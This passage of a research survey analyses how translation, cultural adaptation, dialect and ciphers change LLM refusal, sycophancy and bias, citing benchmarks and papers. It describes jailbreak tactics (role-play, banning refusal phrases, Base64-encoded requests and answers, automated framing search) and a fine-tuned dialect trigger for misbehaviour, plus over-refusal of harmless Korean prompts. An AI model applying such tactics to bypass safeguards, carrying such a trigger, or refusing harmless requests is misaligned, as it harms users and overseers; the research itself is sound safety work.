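Most translation studies change a prompt's language but not its scenario, so a prompt in Korean may still ask about an American agency. Lee and colleagues built a benchmark that varies language and setting separately. It contains 1,235 tasks about weapons, political violence, crime, and leaks of sensitive military or infrastructure information. The 670 tasks that mention something specific to a country each have four versions, in English or Korean and with an American or a Korean setting. Translators replaced each American institution, person or place with a Korean counterpart of similar function and scale, a method called transcreation. The other 565 tasks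 have no national setting and have only two versions, one in English and one in Korean.

Each task comes with up to seven yes-or-no questions about harmful details that an answer might contain. Three judge models answer them by majority vote, and more dangerous details carry more weight. A refusal scores 0 and an answer with every listed detail scores 100. Writing H for a model's average score, Lee and colleagues define

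language effect = H(English) − H(Korean)

context effect = ½ [H(English, US) − H(English, Korean setting) + H(Korean, US) − H(Korean, Korean setting)]

The language effect uses the tasks without a national setting. A positive value means that Korean made the answers less harmful.

Averaged over 14 models, the language effect was about 10 points and the context effect about 4. All but Qwen3 and Gemini 3 Pro scored lower in Korean than in English. Mistral Large 3 had the largest language effect, at 28 points, even though it had been less safe in the low-resource languages of MultiJail.

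The judges were less reliable in Korean. On a calibration sample, their scores correlated with scores based on human labels at 0.86 for the original English prompts and 0.75 for the Korean translations. Human labels alone also gave a positive language effect for all five models in that sample, though only two were significant. Judging errors are therefore unlikely to explain the whole result.

Most of the prompts contained jailbreak tactics, such as role-play or an emotional appeal. Lee and colleagues tested whether these tactics mattered by reducing every task to a plain request of one or two sentences and measuring how often models complied.

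| Models | Language effect on direct requests (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Five closed models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google) | +4.5 |
| Five open models | −6.0 |
| HyperCLOVA X (Korean) | +15.0 |
| Kanana 2 (Korean) | +7.1 |
| K-EXAONE and Solar Open (Korean) | near 0 |
| All 14 | +0.9 |

The average of 0.9 is small mainly because opposite effects cancel out. Closed models remained more cautious in Korean, while open models complied more often, as the 2023 models had in low-resource languages. The two figures are also on different scales, since the 10 points measure how much harmful detail the answers contained and the 0.9 measures how many answers engaged with the request at all. Models complied with only 9.6% of direct requests, so the rate had less room to fall.

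### Why Korean made models more cautious

Lee and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the testers had refined the English prompts repeatedly against models such as GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, and translation may have destroyed wording that made them effective. The Korean prompts had no such refinement, so this is the problem of unequal search again, except that here it makes the new style look safer. This explanation fits the open models well, because their extra caution disappeared once the tactics were gone.

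It can't explain why closed models were also more cautious about plain requests. Lee and colleagues propose that, for these models, Korean itself acts as a signal of risk. Refusals of harmless prompts support this proposal. Each harmful prompt in the benchmark has a harmless partner on a similar topic, so the published refusal rates also show how selectively the models refuse.

| | Harmful refused (%) | Harmless refused (%) | Selectivity (points) |
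|---|---|---|---|
| Closed models, English | 61.2 | 7.0 | 54.2 |
| Closed models, Korean | 65.9 | 11.3 | 54.6 |
| Open models, English | 23.2 | 4.6 | 18.6 |
| Open models, Korean | 26.5 | 5.9 | 20.6 |

The closed models refused about 5 percentage points more of the harmful prompts in Korean than in English, and about 4 points more of the harmless ones. They refused more readily but were hardly better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. When the prompts were also given a Korean setting, the models refused 14.7% of the harmless ones, twice the rate for the original English prompts, although that version covers only some of the tasks.

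This style effect works in the opposite direction from mismatched generalization. One possible explanation is that a model refuses when its estimate of harm passes some threshold, and Korean raises that estimate for every request. Another is that a model refuses more often when it is less sure what a prompt means. In either case, a drop in the attack success rate would be a poor measure of what the model had learned about harm.

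Refusals account for only part of the effect under adversarial prompts. When Lee and colleagues excluded them, the remaining answers still scored about 10 points lower in Korean, and the drop was significant in 12 of the 14 models. They interpret this as the models giving less harmful help. But weaker writing in Korean could also produce vaguer answers, and comparing how detailed the answers to harmless prompts were would help separate caution from ability. The length of the answers doesn't show which explanation is right. The Korean answers had about half as many characters, but Korean writes a whole syllable in one character, and the answers were longer in tokens.

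Which language is safer also varies by request. Lee and colleagues examined 1,048 cases in which a model refused a task in one language and complied in the other. The model complied only in English in 711 of these cases and only in Korean in 336. Someone who tries both languages would therefore get more harmful help than someone who uses only English, even from models that are safer in Korean on average.

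### Failed comprehension in African languages

Researchers who test models in low-resource languages need to know what happened to the requests that a model neither refused nor fulfilled. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models in English and seven African languages and labelled responses as compliance, refusal or deflection. A deflection is an answer, usually off-target, that neither helps with the request nor refuses it. The table shows results for harmful prompts, with the African-language figures averaged over six of the seven languages.

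| Model | Complied, English / African (%) | Refused, English / African (%) | Deflected, English / African (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 39.9 / 38.1 | 56.3 / 17.8 | 3.8 / 44.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8 / 9.3 | 90.7 / 83.1 | 3.5 / 7.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9 / 32.6 | 81.0 / 43.4 | 5.0 / 24.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.9 / 7.5 | 80.7 / 79.9 | 8.4 / 12.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1 / 2.4 | 76.0 / 53.6 | 21.9 / 44.0 |
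| DeepSeek V3.2 | 11.4 / 18.5 | 83.0 / 61.1 | 5.6 / 20.4 |
| Average of all models | 15.8 / 17.2 | 78.1 / 62.7 | 6.1 / 20.1 |

Average compliance barely rose, but refusals fell by 15 points and deflections rose by nearly as much. GPT-3.5 is the clearest example. Its attack success rate was slightly lower in African languages than in English, even though it no longer refused most of the requests.

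A model can deflect a prompt that it understands. Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 22% of the English prompts, which it surely understood, so some of its deflections were probably a way of steering the user elsewhere. As a check, Akinode and colleagues' published rates can be used to compare selectivity and deflection for eight models, because they translated 100 harmless JailbreakBench prompts along with the 100 harmful ones.

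| Model | Selectivity, English | Selectivity, African languages | Harmless deflected, English (%) | Harmless deflected, African languages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57 | 28 | 12 | 39 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 52 | 32 | 11 | 32 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 35 | 13 | 27 |
| Grok 3 | 40 | 26 | 17 | 32 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 46 | 34 | 13 | 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48 | 48 | 16 | 28 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27 | 34 | 12 | 17 |
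| Grok 4.3 | 34 | 42 | 7 | 16 |

Every model deflected more harmless prompts in African languages, which is hard to explain except by poorer comprehension. Selectivity fell in the five models with the largest increases and held steady in the other three, which understood the prompts better. With 100 prompts of each kind, changes of about ten points could be due to chance, but the falls for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 are much larger. Much of the apparent loss of safety in these models may therefore come from a general weakness in the language.

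Human labels suggest a second problem, at least in Amharic. Native speakers labelled 1,500 answers that five models gave to harmful prompts. The models complied with 22% of the Amharic prompts, compared with 29% in Swahili, but they refused only 15% and deflected 63%. In Swahili, they refused 62% and deflected 9%. They deflected about as rarely in Hausa as in Swahili, so they apparently understood the two languages about equally well, yet in Hausa they refused only 43% of the prompts and complied with 48%, as mismatched generalization predicts.

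The size of these failures is uncertain because the main results depend on a judge model, GPT-4.1. The judge agreed with the native speakers' majority label on only 65% of the answers, ranging from 57% in Amharic to 80% in Swahili. It may also have missed some compliance, since the native speakers found compliance in 26% of GPT-5.2's answers, while the judge's rate on the full set was 9%. The two sets of prompts differ, and the native speakers' sample contained no English answers, so it can't provide a corrected gap between English and the African languages.

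Akinode and colleagues also mixed English into some of their African-language prompts. Deflections became less common and average compliance fell slightly in the models tested, so refusals rose. The English words may have helped the models understand what they should refuse. But they could also have acted as triggers, since the prompts again contained English hazard words. In the paper's example, the verb that names the offence stays in English.

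*AfriGuard* makes a tighter comparison by testing each prompt in one of ten African languages and in English, with the same country-specific content. A judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored the answers out of 100 for how safely they handled the prompt. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 96.7 in African languages and 98.8 in English, while Gemma 4 31B scored 68.5 and 87.5, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 32.2 and 76.0. Sol may have favoured Luna, which belongs to the same model family. Llama's score for language quality fell from 74.1 to 8.4, so many of its answers were of little use to anyone, which *AfriGuard* calls "incidental non-assistance".

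A model can also recognise harmful prompts without responding to them safely. AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, a model adapted to African languages, did well at classifying prompts in these languages as safe or unsafe, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed harm and false alarms) of 90.6%. Its answers to such prompts scored only 55.1 for safety. Since it could usually identify a harmful prompt when asked, its low score must come largely from how it answers, whether it fails to refuse or fails to write a coherent reply. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) reports that inside similarly small models, the refusal signal for harmful prompts in four African languages was mostly under 10% of its strength in English.

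### Agreement with the user

If a change of language weakens alignment fine-tuning in general, it should affect more than refusal. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's opinion even when it is false or harmful. They translated prompts on 33 topics into 38 languages and tested six open models with 7 to 24 billion parameters.

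To keep poor writing from affecting the result, the researchers did not ask the models to write anything. They supplied one answer that agrees with the user and one that disagrees or refuses, and calculated the average log-probability that the model gives to the tokens of each:

S(x, y) = (1/N) · Σ log P(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt and y is an answer of N tokens. The model counts as sycophantic on a prompt if the agreeing answer has the higher S. The "zero-shot" languages in the table, such as Khmer and Lao, are almost absent from ordinary instruction data.

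| Model | High-resource (%) | Low-resource (%) | Zero-shot (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1 | 31.5 | 35.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3 | 42.5 | 45.2 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3 | 46.6 | 55.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0 | 52.8 | 57.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0 | 26.9 | 39.2 |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5 | 19.5 | 56.8 |

The rise was about as large on harmless topics as on dangerous ones. For Qwen 2.5, for example, the gap between high-resource and zero-shot languages was 18.2 points on neutral topics and 19.8 on safety-critical ones. Shah and colleagues find it alarming that dangerous topics, which they say most need extra protection, don't get it.

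But a model that understood nothing would also fail equally on every topic. If it had no preference between the two answers, it would favour the agreeing one 50% of the time, and most of the rates move towards that figure. Some models exceeded 70% on dangerous topics in zero-shot languages, which is too high for random choice, but they might have preferred the wording of the agreeing answers regardless of what the user said. Scoring the same pairs of answers without the prompt would test this. Forced choice prevents bad writing from confusing the judge, but it doesn't guarantee that the model understood the question.

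Shah and colleagues also link sycophancy to tokenization, because the models split words in zero-shot languages into many more pieces. Their main evidence is that Sarvam-M, which has a tokenizer built for Indian scripts, was no more sycophantic in the low-resource group, which includes Hindi and Tamil, than in the high-resource group. They call this causal evidence, but Sarvam-M's training also concentrated on Indian languages, so the training data could also explain the result.

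### Translation and cultural adaptation

Translated prompts often describe situations that few speakers of the language would encounter. Some researchers therefore adapt the prompts to local places, institutions and customs. This makes a benchmark more realistic, but it changes the content as well as the language.

Akinode and colleagues also tested the adapted prompts in English, which fills in the missing cells. The table averages their published attack success rates over nine models and, in the second column, also over six African languages.

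| | English (%) | African languages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Original content** | 5.8 | 15.3 |
| **Content adapted to Africa** | 17.0 | 20.5 |

The rate is 14.7 points higher for the adapted African-language prompts than for the original English ones. Translating the original prompts adds 9.5 points, and then adapting their content adds 5.2. If the prompts are adapted first, in English, adaptation adds 11.2 points, more than translation alone does, and translating the adapted prompts adds only 3.5.

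The large effect in English therefore comes from content. Akinode and colleagues acknowledge that the adapted prompts are richer than their sources and not equivalent to them. In their example, a request for a guide to cheating in online exams becomes a question about the tactics Ugandan schools use to cheat. Like many past-tense questions, the new version asks what other people do, and a journalist might well ask it. Greater compliance with such a prompt is weak evidence that cultural grounding makes a model less able to recognise harm.

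Lee and colleagues found that adaptation had the opposite effect. Moving a scenario to Korea lowered the harm score in English for all 14 models. Their translators used a stricter method, substituting one entity for another and keeping the rest of the task the same. Lee and colleagues note that two other Korean benchmarks, CAGE and KSAFE-MM, found higher attack success rates with culturally adapted prompts, and suggest that differences in how the prompts were made explain the disagreement.

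Even a strict substitution can change what counts as a good answer. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a detailed answer to a request about obtaining an untraceable gun when the setting was a US city, but refused and cited local law when the setting was a Korean city. Gun laws differ between the two countries, so the requests differ in content. Models may also know less about Korean agencies and facilities, so they would have fewer harmful details to provide. Neither explanation requires the model to treat a Korean setting as suspicious in itself.

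For two of the Korean models, K-EXAONE and Kanana 2, the effect of language also depended on the setting. Switching from English to Korean lowered their harm scores less in scenarios set in Korea than in American ones, by about 7 to 8 points. Testing these models only on translated American scenarios would overstate how much switching to Korean lowers harm in Korean scenarios.

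## Dialects and the identity of the speaker

A dialect usually changes a request less than translation does, but it reveals more about the person asking. Someone who asks for a bread recipe in African American English, a dialect spoken mainly by Black Americans, wants the same recipe as someone who asks in standard American English. But the wording hints at the speaker's background, and perhaps at race or class. It is hard to see how a dialect could be fair evidence of what a user intends, though tone or technical vocabulary may be.

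A model could respond to a dialect by refusing more or less often, giving worse answers, or associating the speaker with negative traits. Evidence for one of these effects is not evidence for the others. For example, a model that associates a dialect with laziness may still refuse the same requests in that dialect as in the standard one.

### Chinese dialects and prompt search

Huang and colleagues reported that harmful requests in classical Chinese, an old written form that nobody now speaks, got past the safeguards of current models. They also used an automated search that tries different framings of a request and keeps those that work. Since the unusual language and the search were always used together, either could have caused the failures.

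Xu (2026), in *What Drives Dialectal Jailbreaks?*, separated them. The study added Shanghainese and Cantonese, living varieties of Chinese with their own vocabulary and grammar. It tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Reasoner on 50 AdvBench requests under six conditions for each of the three varieties, for a total of 1,800 evaluations. Three conditions used the search. In one of these, Xu froze the options for cultural framing, and in another, the options for the form of the language. The table pools the published results, with 300 evaluations in each row.

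| Condition | Automated search | Successes out of 300 | Range over six cells (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English original | No | 5 | 0–2 |
| Mandarin translation | No | 8 | 2–6 |
| Dialect translation | No | 9 | 0–8 |
| Dialect, cultural framing frozen | Yes | 300 | 100 |
| Standard Mandarin, language form frozen | Yes | 299 | 98–100 |
| Dialect, nothing frozen | Yes | 300 | 100 |

Plain translation into a dialect produced 9 successes, compared with 5 in English, a difference that chance could easily explain. The Mandarin translations involve no dialect, so each model's three Mandarin cells are effectively repeats. Even so, GPT-4o's rate varied between 2% and 6% across them. With the search running, standard Mandarin worked as well as any dialect. A study that compared only the first and last rows would have found a rise from 2% to 100% and could easily have attributed it to dialect.

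The search combines a stock of framing options with repeated attempts. Xu replaced the options with culturally neutral ones and ran the search in English, Mandarin and a Chinese register. It succeeded on every request, after 1.2 to 1.5 queries on average. The first attempt usually worked, which suggests that framing matters more than repetition. Framing adds context and instructions to a request, so competing objectives are a more likely explanation than an unfamiliar dialect.

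Every request in the ablation already succeeds in standard Mandarin, so a dialect can't raise the success rate, even if it would help a weaker attack. The number of queries is more informative because it could still change. With neutral framing, GPT-4o took 1.24 queries in English and 1.36 in the Chinese register, while DeepSeek-Reasoner took 1.52 and 1.40. Neither model shows a clear advantage for the less familiar language, although 50 requests are too few to rule out a small one.

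The 98% to 100% figures also depend heavily on the scoring. GPT-4o judged how fully each answer carried out the request and gave it up to 100 points. A keyword check could add 20 more, and a total of 80 or more counted as success. A second judge, Qwen-Max, put the success rate with search at 88.8% on a sample. Without the keyword bonus, GPT-4o would have counted only about 5% of the 303 answers in that sample as successes, and Qwen-Max about 45%. Roughly half of the answers came from conditions with search, so GPT-4o's success rate for that half would be about 10% at most without the bonus. But the search stopped as soon as an answer reached 80, and it might have found stronger answers if it had continued. The argument depends on the gap between the conditions with and without search, and both judges still found a large one.

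Plain dialect may matter more in other models and languages. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) gave six models 400 explicitly harmful prompts in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, a creole that draws heavily on English. Native speakers judged whether each answer was harmful and, separately, whether the model had understood the prompt. Attack success rates were higher in the two Nigerian languages than in English for most models, with no search involved. The models' poor comprehension of Yoruba limited the rates in that language.

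### Stated identity and dialect

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, report a "dialect jailbreak" in which dialect reduces refusals to near zero. In every condition, they asked two open models to complete the same 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia. In some conditions, the user stated an identity in standard English, such as being a Black male sales executive. In others, the user stated no identity and wrote the instruction in African American English, Singlish (Singaporean English) or standard English. Qwen3-VL 8B never refused. The table shows the refusal rates for Gemma 3 12B.

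| Identity, and dialect when unstated | Identity stated (%) | Identity not stated (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Black, African American English | 28.9 | 5.4 |
| White, standard English | 20.7 | 4.5 |
| Singaporean, Singlish | 18.8 | 0.8 |

In the middle row, which involves no dialect, removing the biography lowers refusals from 20.7% to 4.5%. Refusals in African American English were slightly more common than in standard English without a biography, so the supposed jailbreak seems to come mostly from leaving out the biography. Singlish drew fewer refusals than standard English, but the study used only one instruction in each dialect, and the Singlish one may have been clearer about what the user wanted.

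The word "jailbreak" is also misleading because the prompts were harmless. Of 1,743 supposed refusals, 1,705 were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, and only 38 were explicit refusals. A drop in such replies improves service but doesn't show that a harmful request would succeed in dialect. The effect of stated identity is more convincing. Changing "White" to "Black" in an otherwise identical biography raised the rate by 8 points, so Gemma responded more to declared identity than to implied identity.

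### Accuracy in African American English

A model may give worse answers to a request written in a dialect, even when the request isn't sensitive. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 2,850 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and 1,333 logic questions from BigBench Hard. A language model converted every question into African American English. The table averages the published accuracies over the seven models.

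| Subject | Standard English (%) | African American English (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and mathematics | 64.4 | 57.1 | 7.3 |
| Social science | 70.5 | 59.4 | 11.0 |
| Humanities | 65.7 | 55.4 | 10.3 |
| Symbolic and logical reasoning | 47.0 | 43.2 | 3.8 |

GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest model tested, was not spared. Its accuracy in social science fell from 85.3% to 71.1%.

Some of the loss may come from the conversion. Native speakers rated the realism of a sample of converted sentences at about 8 out of 10. When the researchers converted questions back into standard English, 93.7% kept their meaning. If the other 6.3% all lost their meaning and their answers changed from right to wrong, scores would fall by about 6 points. This could account for the whole fall in logic and most of the fall in science, but not for the falls in social science and the humanities. Conversion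 can also make a question less clear without changing its overall meaning, and there are many chances for this in exam questions.

The models' explanations were also easier to read when the question was in African American English. The Flesch score, which is higher for text with shorter words and sentences, rose by 5 to 11 points, roughly from college level to the last year of high school. The study treats this as a sign of less sophisticated answers. It could also be a reasonable attempt to match the user's register, and readability alone can't show whether an answer is condescending or just clear.

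A ten-point drop in the refusal rate in the same dialect could therefore mean that the model understands the requests less well, though recognising a harmful request is usually easier than answering an exam question on the same subject.

### Covert prejudice

Some of the strongest evidence that models judge speakers by dialect comes from Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They adapted the matched-guise technique from sociolinguistics, in which listeners rate the same message in two dialects without learning who is speaking. Their main materials were 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a standard English translation. They put each version into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured the probability of various adjectives coming next. For an adjective x, the association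 with African American English is

q(x) = (1/n) · Σ log [P(x | aᵢ) / P(x | sᵢ)]

Here aᵢ and sᵢ are the prompts with the two versions of tweet i. A positive value means the dialect makes the adjective more probable. Results were similar with unpaired tweets, which are more realistic but let topic vary with dialect.

They tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The adjectives the models most associated with the dialect were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that experiments have recorded in people. The associations were much more positive when prompts named the group. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the top adjectives were all positive when the prompt named the group and all negative when only the dialect indicated it.

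The dialect also affected the models' decisions. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a short text by the defendant, models chose conviction 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the defendant was guilty of murder, they chose death over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. Tests with Appalachian English and with deliberately garbled text suggest that the models were not simply reacting badly to any departure from standard English.

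Hofmann and colleagues studied the effect of preference training by comparing GPT-3, which had none, with GPT-3.5. The table gives the average favourability of the top adjectives on a scale from −2 to 2.

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Group named | +0.22 | +1.05 |
| Dialect only | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Preference training apparently improved the model's associations with the group's name but barely changed its response to the dialect. The study plausibly suggests that this is because common preference datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. If so, the tuning would have changed how the model responds to explicit content, with little effect on how it responds to style.

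But the comparison involves one pair of models and nine prompts, and GPT-3.5 differs from GPT-3 in more than preference training. The published means and standard deviations give a 95% interval of about −0.3 to +0.55 for the change in the dialect condition, so a moderate improvement there is possible, though probably not one as large as the 0.83 for the named group. The conditions also differ in more than style, because one asks about a group and the other about the writer of a particular tweet. A test closer to the style shift defined earlier would ask about the same individual in both conditions, stating the person's race in one and using dialect in the other.

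### Tests on newer models

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, used the same 2,019 pairs with Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini. They asked the models for ratings from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, which tested for bias in the written answers and not just in the probabilities. The standard English tweets scored higher on positive traits and lower on negative ones, though most effects were small to moderate. The effects generally grew when the model saw both versions together, as it might when ranking job applicants.

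The largest differences were in articulation, incoherence and unsophistication. These ratings concern the text at least as much as its author, and a model that rates informal spelling as less articulate may be applying the standard of English taught in schools. That is still a bias against the dialect, but saying so is a weaker claim than saying that the model associates the dialect's speakers with laziness or aggression.

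Naming the dialect did not reliably reduce the bias, and in side-by-side comparisons it increased the bias of DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contrary to the 2024 result, but the earlier study named a racial group rather than a dialect. Both results could hold if tuning taught models to be careful about mentions of race but not about the name of a dialect, which would be an even narrower lesson than avoiding explicit prejudice.

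An attempted fix also had a narrow effect. The researchers trained Llama on dialect pairs to give both versions of a tweet the rating it had originally given the standard English one. When the model rated tweets separately, as in training, the gap shrank for half of the 12 traits and grew for others. When it compared tweets side by side, the gap shrank for only 4. The training did not teach the model a general rule to ignore dialect.

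In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) applied the probability method to ten open models, with 260 sentences in four varieties and adjectives that a landlord, neighbour or roommate might use. Negative adjectives became more probable after African American English (average q of +0.15) and Nigerian Pidgin (+0.12), and less probable after Nigerian Standard English (−0.17). Both Nigerian varieties point to the same nationality, so prejudice against Nigerians can't be the whole explanation. Abdullah and Orji attribute the difference to prestige.

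The penalty may also come from the models' unfamiliarity with a dialect. African American English and Pidgin were much harder for the models to predict than the other two varieties, and average difficulty correlated with the average penalty at 0.92. A correlation across four varieties is weak evidence, but other results also suggest this explanation for Pidgin. Pidgin raised the probability of "loud" and "quiet" by nearly the same amount, and raised "reliable" more than "unreliable", which a consistent stereotype would not do. Its effects were also small, only modestly larger than those of changing trivial details such as a person's favourite colour. For African American English, the negative word in such pairs usually rose more, so the evidence for a real stereotype is stronger.

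### Misbehaviour tied to a dialect

Preliminary experiments with Qwen2.5 14B suggest that fine-tuning can also make a model behave differently depending on the dialect of the question. The model answered a small set of questions ten times each in standard and African American English, and GPT-4o rated how well aligned the answers were. The released model scored almost the same in both dialects.

A second version was trained on bad medical advice in answer to standard English questions. Such training can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow kind of harmful answer also misbehaves on unrelated questions. On most of the test questions, this version scored better in African American English than in standard English, so the misbehaviour seems to have carried over only partly to a dialect absent from the training data. If that result holds up, style can limit the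 spread of bad behaviour as well as refusal.

A third version trained on about 7,000 examples, half pairing African American English with bad answers and half pairing standard English with good ones. It scored much lower in African American English on every question. This is unsurprising, because the dialect in the training examples reliably predicted whether the answer was good or bad. The result shows that a model can learn a dialect as a trigger, but it doesn't show that ordinary tuning teaches one. The second version is more relevant to ordinary tuning, but its result comes from one model and a few questions, some of which didn't fit the pattern. Unfamiliar wording in standard English might also have weakened the misbehaviour just as much, and the experiments had no control to test this.

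## Ciphers, encodings and language games

Encoding a request seems to be the cleanest way to change its style. Changing the tense, putting the request into verse or translating it all leave some doubt about whether the meaning has changed. A cipher applies a fixed rule to the letters, and anyone who knows the rule can reverse it to recover the original exactly, so nobody needs to check whether a rewriter softened the request. ROT13, for example, moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and applying it again restores the original.

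An encoding preserves a request's content only for a reader who can decode it, and a model may not be able to. People rarely encode ordinary requests, so a model could also reasonably treat the encoding as a sign that the user may be hiding something. Encoded prompts often explain the code or ask for an answer in it, which adds an instruction that the plain request didn't have.

### Base64 and the two kinds of failure

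*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two explanations for why jailbreaks work, "mismatched generalization" and "competing objectives". Mismatched generalization occurs because developers pretrain models on far more varied text than they use for safety training, so a model picks up abilities that the safety training doesn't cover. For example, a model that can read Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols, may follow a harmful request written in it because it never learned to refuse one. The objectives that compete with safety can come from pretraining as well as from instructions, because a model trained to continue text plausibly is unlikely to break off an answer it has begun.

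Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3 on 32 harmful prompts from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. The developers had used such prompts to guide training, so the content was probably familiar to the models and the encoding was new, as a test of style shift requires.

The main evidence for competing objectives comes from prompts that kept the request in plain English and added an instruction. GPT-4 complied with 25% of requests when the instruction prohibited common refusal phrases, and with none when the researchers reversed the instruction. Role-play prompts can exploit the same conflict.

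The main evidence for mismatched generalization comes from Base64. The researchers labelled every answer by hand, marking it "unclear" if it was off-topic or showed that the model had not understood.

| Form of the prompt | GPT-4: complied / refused / unclear (%) | Claude v1.3: complied / refused / unclear (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 3 / 94 / 3 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| Only the request in Base64 | 9 / 88 / 3 | 0 / 97 / 3 |
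| Only the answer in Base64 | 6 / 94 / 0 | 3 / 94 / 3 |
| Request and answer in Base64 | 34 / 66 / 0 | 38 / 56 / 6 |
| ROT13 | 16 / 22 / 62 | 3 / 6 / 91 |

Encoding only the request is the closest of these to a pure style shift, and it had almost no effect. GPT-4 complied with 3 prompts when they were encoded and 1 when they were not, and Claude complied with none either way. In another variant, which the paper calls raw Base64, GPT-4 complied with 5 and Claude with 1. With 32 prompts, chance could easily produce differences this small.

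The large effect appeared only when the answer was in Base64 too. In numbers of prompts, the extra effect of combining the two is

GPT-4: (11 − 3) − (2 − 1) = 7

Claude v1.3: (12 − 0) − (1 − 0) = 11

The instruction to encode the answer can't explain this by itself, since it had little effect on plain requests. Wei and colleagues suggest that the words a model has already written help steer it towards refusing, in which case encoding the answer removes that influence. Refusals in training data are also nearly always in ordinary language, so a model may have little practice at writing one in Base64. Safety training may therefore have failed partly because it didn't cover encoded answers.

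The ROT13 results show that a model can look safer when it understands an encoding poorly. Judged by compliance alone, GPT-4 was about twice as safe in ROT13 as in Base64, but only 12 of its 32 ROT13 answers were clear, and 5 of those 12 complied. GPT-3.5 looked very safe in Base64, complying with 3% of requests, because 91% of its answers were unclear.

Wei and colleagues conclude that larger models can acquire new vulnerabilities along with new abilities, and predict that a later model might read ROT13 reliably. They argue for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter that can't decode Base64, for example, can't flag a harmful request written in it. This is a good argument about filters, but it is less conclusive about the model itself, because the ability to decode a request could also help a model judge it.

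### Measuring ability and safety in the same cipher

A high attack success rate on encoded requests is weak evidence about generalization unless the model can also do ordinary tasks in the same encoding. Wei and colleagues had only one harmless control prompt. Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) measured both attack success and ordinary task performance in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, using the same cipher for harmful requests and benchmark questions.

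They require a transformation T to meet three conditions:

1. It is invertible, so T⁻¹(T(x)) = x for every text x.
2. It produces text unlike ordinary variation in language.
3. It follows a simple, fixed rule, so that reading the text doesn't become a puzzle.

They acknowledge that invertibility alone doesn't guarantee that meaning survives. Their main transformation is a substitution cipher, in which each letter always has the same replacement. Writing f(x) for the model's answer to x, they define

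Uₒ = average of U(f(x)), Uₜ = average of U(T⁻¹(f(T(x))))

Aₒ = average of A(f(x)), Aₜ = average of A(T⁻¹(f(T(x))))

U is 1 for a correct answer to a benchmark question, and A is 1 for a harmful answer to an AdvBench request. The subscripts show whether the input is original or transformed. If alignment generalized as well as ability, A would change about as little as U. Li and colleagues use the term "alignment–utility asymmetry" for cases where a model keeps most of its ability but gives harmful answers much more often.

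The researchers decoded each answer before two judge models rated it. An answer counted as harmful only if both judges gave it at least 3 out of 5. Each measure used 100 test items.

The models could not use the cipher at first. GPT-4.1 mini answered no benchmark questions correctly in it and gave no harmful answers. Li and colleagues therefore fine-tuned five models on ciphered examples, 10% of which paired harmful requests with harmful answers. The table gives averages over three runs. ARC-Challenge is a set of multiple-choice science questions.

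| Model | MMLU, plain / cipher (%) | ARC-Challenge, plain / cipher (%) | GSM8K, plain / cipher (%) | Harmful answers, plain / cipher (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62.7 / 53.0 | 89.0 / 90.0 | 83.0 / 88.0 | 13.3 / 74.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.0 / 37.0 | 57.3 / 72.3 | 63.3 / 64.3 | 3.7 / 67.7 |
| Gemma 7B | 36.7 / 28.0 | 78.7 / 65.0 | 54.7 / 55.3 | 18.7 / 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54.7 / 40.0 | 75.0 / 68.3 | 75.0 / 4.7 | 3.7 / 67.0 |
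| Mistral 7B | 32.3 / 29.0 | 75.0 / 68.7 | 52.7 / 54.0 | 80.3 / 78.0 |

GPT-4.1 mini lost about 10 points on MMLU and nothing on the other two benchmarks, while its rate of harmful answers rose by 61 points. Llama 3 and Gemma 7B show much the same pattern. Mistral 7B doesn't, because after fine-tuning it was already giving harmful answers to 80% of plain requests. Qwen2.5 is a mixed case because it could hardly solve the mathematics problems in cipher.

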